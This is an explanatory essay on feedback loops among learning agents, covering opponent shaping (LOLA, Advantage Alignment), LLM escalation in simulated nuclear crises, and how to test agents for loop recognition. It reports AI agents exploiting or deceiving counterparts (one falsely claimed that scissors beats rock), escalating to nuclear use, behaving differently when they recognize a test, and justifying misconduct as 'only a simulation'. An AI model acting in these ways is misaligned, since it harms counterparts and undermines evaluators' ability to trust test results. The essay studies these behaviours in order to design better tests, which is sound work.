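Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Standard methods treat everything outside the agent as fixed, including other agents that are learning at the same time.

In the server game, each program scores 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both run at full speed. If only one holds back, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. Suppose the first program holds back with probability p and the second with probability q. The first program's average score is then 1 + 4q − p − pq. For any fixed q, raising p lowers this score, so the first program learns to hold back less. The second program learns the same thing, and both end up at full speed.

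Repeating the game lets the programs reward each other's restraint, but ordinary learners rarely discover this. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of ordinary learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the equivalent of going at full speed. Each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. The learners ended up losing about 2 points per round.

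Language models start out more cooperative because they have learned from human writing, but training each agent only for its own score removes this advantage. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes training models from several families this way on three games. All of them became greedy. In one game, players exchange messages about how much each values some coins and then propose how to divide them. The trained agents told the truth about their valuations but still demanded all the coins.

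Piche and colleagues also cite a real example of the problem, in which programs collecting training data for language models competed to download code from small hosting sites. Together, the programs sent so many requests that some of the sites went down.

### Taking the other agent's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent changes its settings to score better against the other agent as it will be after its next learning step, whereas an ordinary learner optimizes against the other agent as it is now. The LOLA agent can influence the other agent's learning step because the other agent learns from how the LOLA agent treats it.

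Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' settings, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total scores. The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as agent 1's settings change, and ∇₂ means the same for agent 2. Agent 1 then updates its settings as follows:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The step sizes δ and η control how far the agents move in each update. An ordinary learner uses only the term δ∇₁V₁, which improves its score if the other agent stays the same. LOLA adds a term that multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's settings by how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

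Suppose the first program in the server game holds back with probability r if the second program held back in the last round, and otherwise goes at full speed. Let r be one half, and let the second program hold back half the time.

Raising r lowers the first program's score by 0.75 points per unit, so an ordinary learner would reduce r. But a higher r also gives the second program more reason to hold back. Each unit of r adds 3 points to what the second program gains from a unit of extra restraint, and each unit of that restraint adds 3 points to the first program's score. LOLA's extra term is therefore 3 × 3 × η, or 9η. If η is greater than 1/12, this term exceeds the 0.75-point loss, and the first program learns to reward restraint more often.

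In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat without being programmed to. An agent also did better by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, so a purely selfish agent would have a reason to use it.

When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. The paper's method, also called COLA, corrects this inconsistency. *LOQA* (2024) describes other successors, including SOS, which blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces a method that instead penalizes large changes in an agent's behavior at each update.

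LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 49 billion billion pairs of them.

### Teaching language models to reciprocate

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoided this calculation by letting one model observe how another changed. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and they played five episodes of 20 rounds. One agent, the ordinary learner, updated its settings after each episode. The other, the "shaper", updated only after all five, so its total score depended partly on what the learner had learned from its moves. The shaper also received a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred.

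The shaper learned to lead its opponent into exploitable positions in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. In games that rewarded coordination, it led the opponent toward better outcomes for both. An agent that understands how its counterpart learns can therefore use that knowledge to end a destructive loop or to profit from one.

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which relies on an action's "advantage", meaning how much better it turned out than the average result. An ordinary learner weights the action it took at time t by its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

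A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage from the same round, and the sum is over the first agent's earlier advantages. The discount factor γ makes recent rounds count more, and β sets the strength of the additional term.

For example, suppose holding back has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its counterpart, β is 0.5, and there is no discounting. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes holding back more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −4, so training makes holding back less likely. The agent learns to be generous when its earlier interactions with a counterpart have gone well for it, and to retaliate when they have gone badly.

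The table shows average scores per round in the game about dividing coins, for agents based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B model.

| What the agent was trained with | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' combined score | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

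Agents that maximize the combined score do best with one another, but a greedy agent takes most of their winnings. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment score somewhat lower with one another but lose very little to a greedy agent.

A more demanding check is to train a new agent to beat a finished one. Piche and colleagues did this against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent was exploiting it. Rock-paper-scissors decided which agent valued the coins more, and one of the new agent's tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS accepted. A new agent trained against the Advantage Alignment agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

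The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires every agent's advantages, which are available in a simulation but not in a real market, though the finished agent no longer needs them.

None of these experiments trains an agent to recognize a loop. Each agent plays a game with another player and only has to learn how to treat that player. An agent in a real market first has to work out whether anyone is reacting to it.

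Reciprocity can also be the wrong behavior to teach, because a seller that rewards its rival for not undercutting it has learned to collude. Training for markets therefore has to count buyers' losses as well as sellers' gains.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Crisis simulations are useful for testing how language models behave without special training in de-escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each lead a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

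All five models tested escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 percent of its actions there, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. These models are now very old, but newer ones also escalate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did in 95 percent. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

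The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose one. The mildest option they used was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Recognizing the danger did not reliably help. In one game, Claude described a spiral where each side might mistake the other's defensive preparations for a planned attack, and chose to de-escalate. In another, it wrote "We are in an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then greatly expanded its nuclear attacks because backing down would look weak. The chat agent Ash had similarly described the problem in a loop but did not end the loop.

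The models' behavior also changed with the situation. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look restrained. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasized coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

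Escalation looks much less common when researchers ask models one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 76 crisis scenarios, asking each question five times. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and an attack in less than 2 percent.

Repeated turns explain part of the contrast with Payne's results. If a model had a 10 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option in each turn, it would choose one at least once in about 81 percent of 16-turn games. Payne's games also let each side respond to the other, so one threat could lead to the next. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the escalation came from that feedback.

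### Objections to the crisis simulations

Each of Payne's games ended with a winner. If conceding mainly brings a player closer to defeat, a refusal to concede is weak evidence about retry storms, where both sides gain by stopping. It is more relevant to auctions or price wars, where the agent that backs down may lose something.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the player responsible knew the move was accidental. Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme (but still very aggressive) action. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions this design. Accidents never made a move milder, so they could only escalate the conflict. They are still useful in a test, because agents in real loops also have to respond to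 actions they cannot identify as mistakes.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about language models but not about how people would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on accepting a limited defeat. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation. It is plausible but untested, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that the cause is not known.

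Simple instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B. When they told it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and it launched no nuclear attacks. Making its choices less random cut the score by up to 48 percent.

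This is encouraging, but because all eight countries had the same instruction, the experiment does not show what would happen to one restrained country among seven aggressive ones. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so an agent that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

### Why recorded data can hide a loop

A common way to test a trading program is to run it on past market data. This can show whether the program would have made money, but recorded prices cannot react to its trades, so the test cannot reveal a feedback loop.

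The error can be large. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, the program behind the flash crash would sell 900 a minute in a test on recorded data, but 1,636 a minute in a live market where each contract it sells changes hands five times.

Market simulators include other traders, so they can reproduce feedback loops between trading programs. ABIDES, an open-source simulator released in 2019, runs an artificial exchange where thousands of programs can send orders and react to one another's trades. It also simulates the delays before orders and news arrive, which can determine whether a loop settles. But the simulated traders only behave in ways their programmers thought to include, so a simulator can miss a loop that depends on other behavior.

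EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them. A firm must check that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must test the algorithm separately from the live market, then introduce it with preset limits, such as on the number and value of its orders. Firms must also run yearly stress tests at twice their highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

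Doubling the volume tests whether a firm's systems can handle heavy traffic, but does not by itself show how other programs would respond to the firm's orders, which determines the loop gain. The regulation also applies only to financial trading, so it does not cover a bookseller's repricing program.

### A test for recognizing loops

A test of loop recognition should include counterparts that look alike at first but require different responses. Suppose the agent sells lamps for 3 percent more than another shop and updates its price once a day. The tester randomly assigns the agent one of four counterparts without telling it which.

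| Counterpart | How it sets its price | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Copies the agent's last price | Break the loop |
| Harmless loop | Charges halfway between a fixed cost and the agent's last price | Continue |
| No reaction | Raises its price 3 percent a day, whatever the agent does | Continue |
| Common cause | Passes on a cost that rises 3 percent a day for both shops | Pass on the cost |

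Three of the counterparts can produce the same 3 percent daily rise, so an agent cannot pass by stopping whenever prices go up. The harmless loop tests whether the agent treats every reaction as a problem. Its loop gain is about 0.52, so prices soon settle.

The counterparts' prices should also vary randomly, for example by about 2 percent. An agent can still identify the runaway loop by skipping two daily increases. If the counterpart is copying it, the counterpart's price will stop rising. Otherwise, the price will be about 6 percent higher, three times the random variation. In the common-cause case, the two skipped increases cost about 9 percent of one day's revenue. These figures are a baseline for judging how quickly a more sophisticated agent detects the loop and how much revenue it loses in doing so.

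The tester should measure time to detection both by when the agent first identifies the loop and by when it changes its behavior. An agent that identifies a loop on day three but keeps raising its price has not passed. Claude's behavior in simulated nuclear crises shows why both measures are necessary.

Testing an agent's false alarm rate takes many trials when harmful loops are rare. Suppose one counterpart in 200 is part of a harmful loop, roughly the share of reverts between Wikipedia bots that Geiger and Halfaker judged to be real conflicts. If an agent catches 95 percent of loops and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless cases, only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident of such a low rate, a tester would need about 600 harmless trials with no false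 alarms.

An agent would learn very slowly if only one training example in 200 contained a loop, so developers would probably use many more. But an agent that sees loops in half of its training examples may learn to expect them that often. The final test should therefore include a realistic proportion of loops, or the developer should require stronger evidence before the agent acts.

The tester should measure loss before exit as the difference between the agent's profit and that of an agent that knew from the start what kind of counterpart it had. This difference includes the cost of probes and false alarms as well as the damage from the loop. The tester should separately record what buyers pay, because an agent could otherwise score well by settling into a high price with its competitor.

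The tester can measure exploitability by stopping the agent from learning and training a new counterpart to earn as much as possible from it, as Piche and colleagues did. For example, a competitor might discover that copying the agent's prices makes the agent suspect a loop and stop raising them, even when the agent's costs are rising. The result depends on how well the new counterpart learns, so failing to find a weakness does not prove that none exists.

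Testers should also run the agent against counterparts it did not encounter in training, such as a competitor that takes a week to respond, a loop of three shops, or a language model that sometimes changes its strategy. Changing the 3 percent to 4 percent would be too easy a test. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. A single good result could therefore be luck, so testers need to repeat each case many times.

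The same design works for other loops. A chat agent could be tested against a bot that answers everything, a scheduled sender that ignores replies, and a person who needs a long conversation. The tester would measure wasted tokens instead of lost profit, and count an abandoned customer as the harm from a false alarm. The retry storm simulations are already a suitable model for requests to a server, and the controls could include a crashed server that stays down no matter how many retries it receives.

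### When a model knows it is a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Models in Vending-Bench Arena also sometimes justified misconduct on the grounds that they were in a simulation.

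A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation could bias a loop test in either direction. The model might check its counterpart more carefully because it expects a trick, or let a price keep rising because no real customer would pay it. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling the models that their actions had real-world consequences and not mentioning the simulation. But a model may not believe this, especially if the countries in the scenario have names like Red and Purple.

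Testers would do better to hide loops within long stretches of ordinary work and avoid obvious clues, such as a counterpart whose price rises by exactly 3 percent every day. They can also run the same cases with and without telling the model that they are tests. If the results differ substantially, the better result is a poor guide to normal behavior. Similar results don't rule out a problem, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

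Hard limits outside the model depend less on whether the model thinks it is in a test. A price ceiling in separate software, for example, works the same way in either case. Developers should test these limits separately from the agent, because a ceiling that stops runaway prices can make it look as if the agent recognized the loop.

### Moving from simulation to real counterparts

Results often fail to carry over even between simulations. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when it had a deadline, and Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Piche and colleagues found that their agents could be sensitive to the required answer format. A real market differs from a simulation in many more ways than deadlines, language and answer format.

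A failed test is more informative than a successful one. If an agent can't leave a loop with a simple program that copies its price, there is little reason to trust it with a more complicated counterpart. If it succeeds, it may only have learned how the simulator behaves. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that, for military uses, wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe to rely on. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well multi-agent tests match real use.

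Developers often try to address this gap with a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data and records what it would do but takes no action. A shadow trial can show whether the agent raises false alarms in a real market, but not whether it would leave a loop, because a counterpart can't react to prices the agent never posts.

A small live trial can show whether competitors are reacting to the agent's prices. A bookseller could let the agent price 50 of its 10,000 books, with a fixed ceiling and floor for each, and have it skip occasional price changes at random times. The bookseller could then compare competitors' prices after skipped and unskipped changes, add the competitors' response times and pricing rules to the simulator, and test the agent again before giving it more books.

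Even this trial could miss loops that appear only at a larger scale. Competitors may ignore a seller that changes 50 prices but respond when it changes thousands. If many sellers adopt the same agent, it may mostly compete with copies of itself, which would have been rare in the trial. The bookseller would therefore need to keep the price limits and repeat the random pauses as the agent takes on more books or the competition changes.
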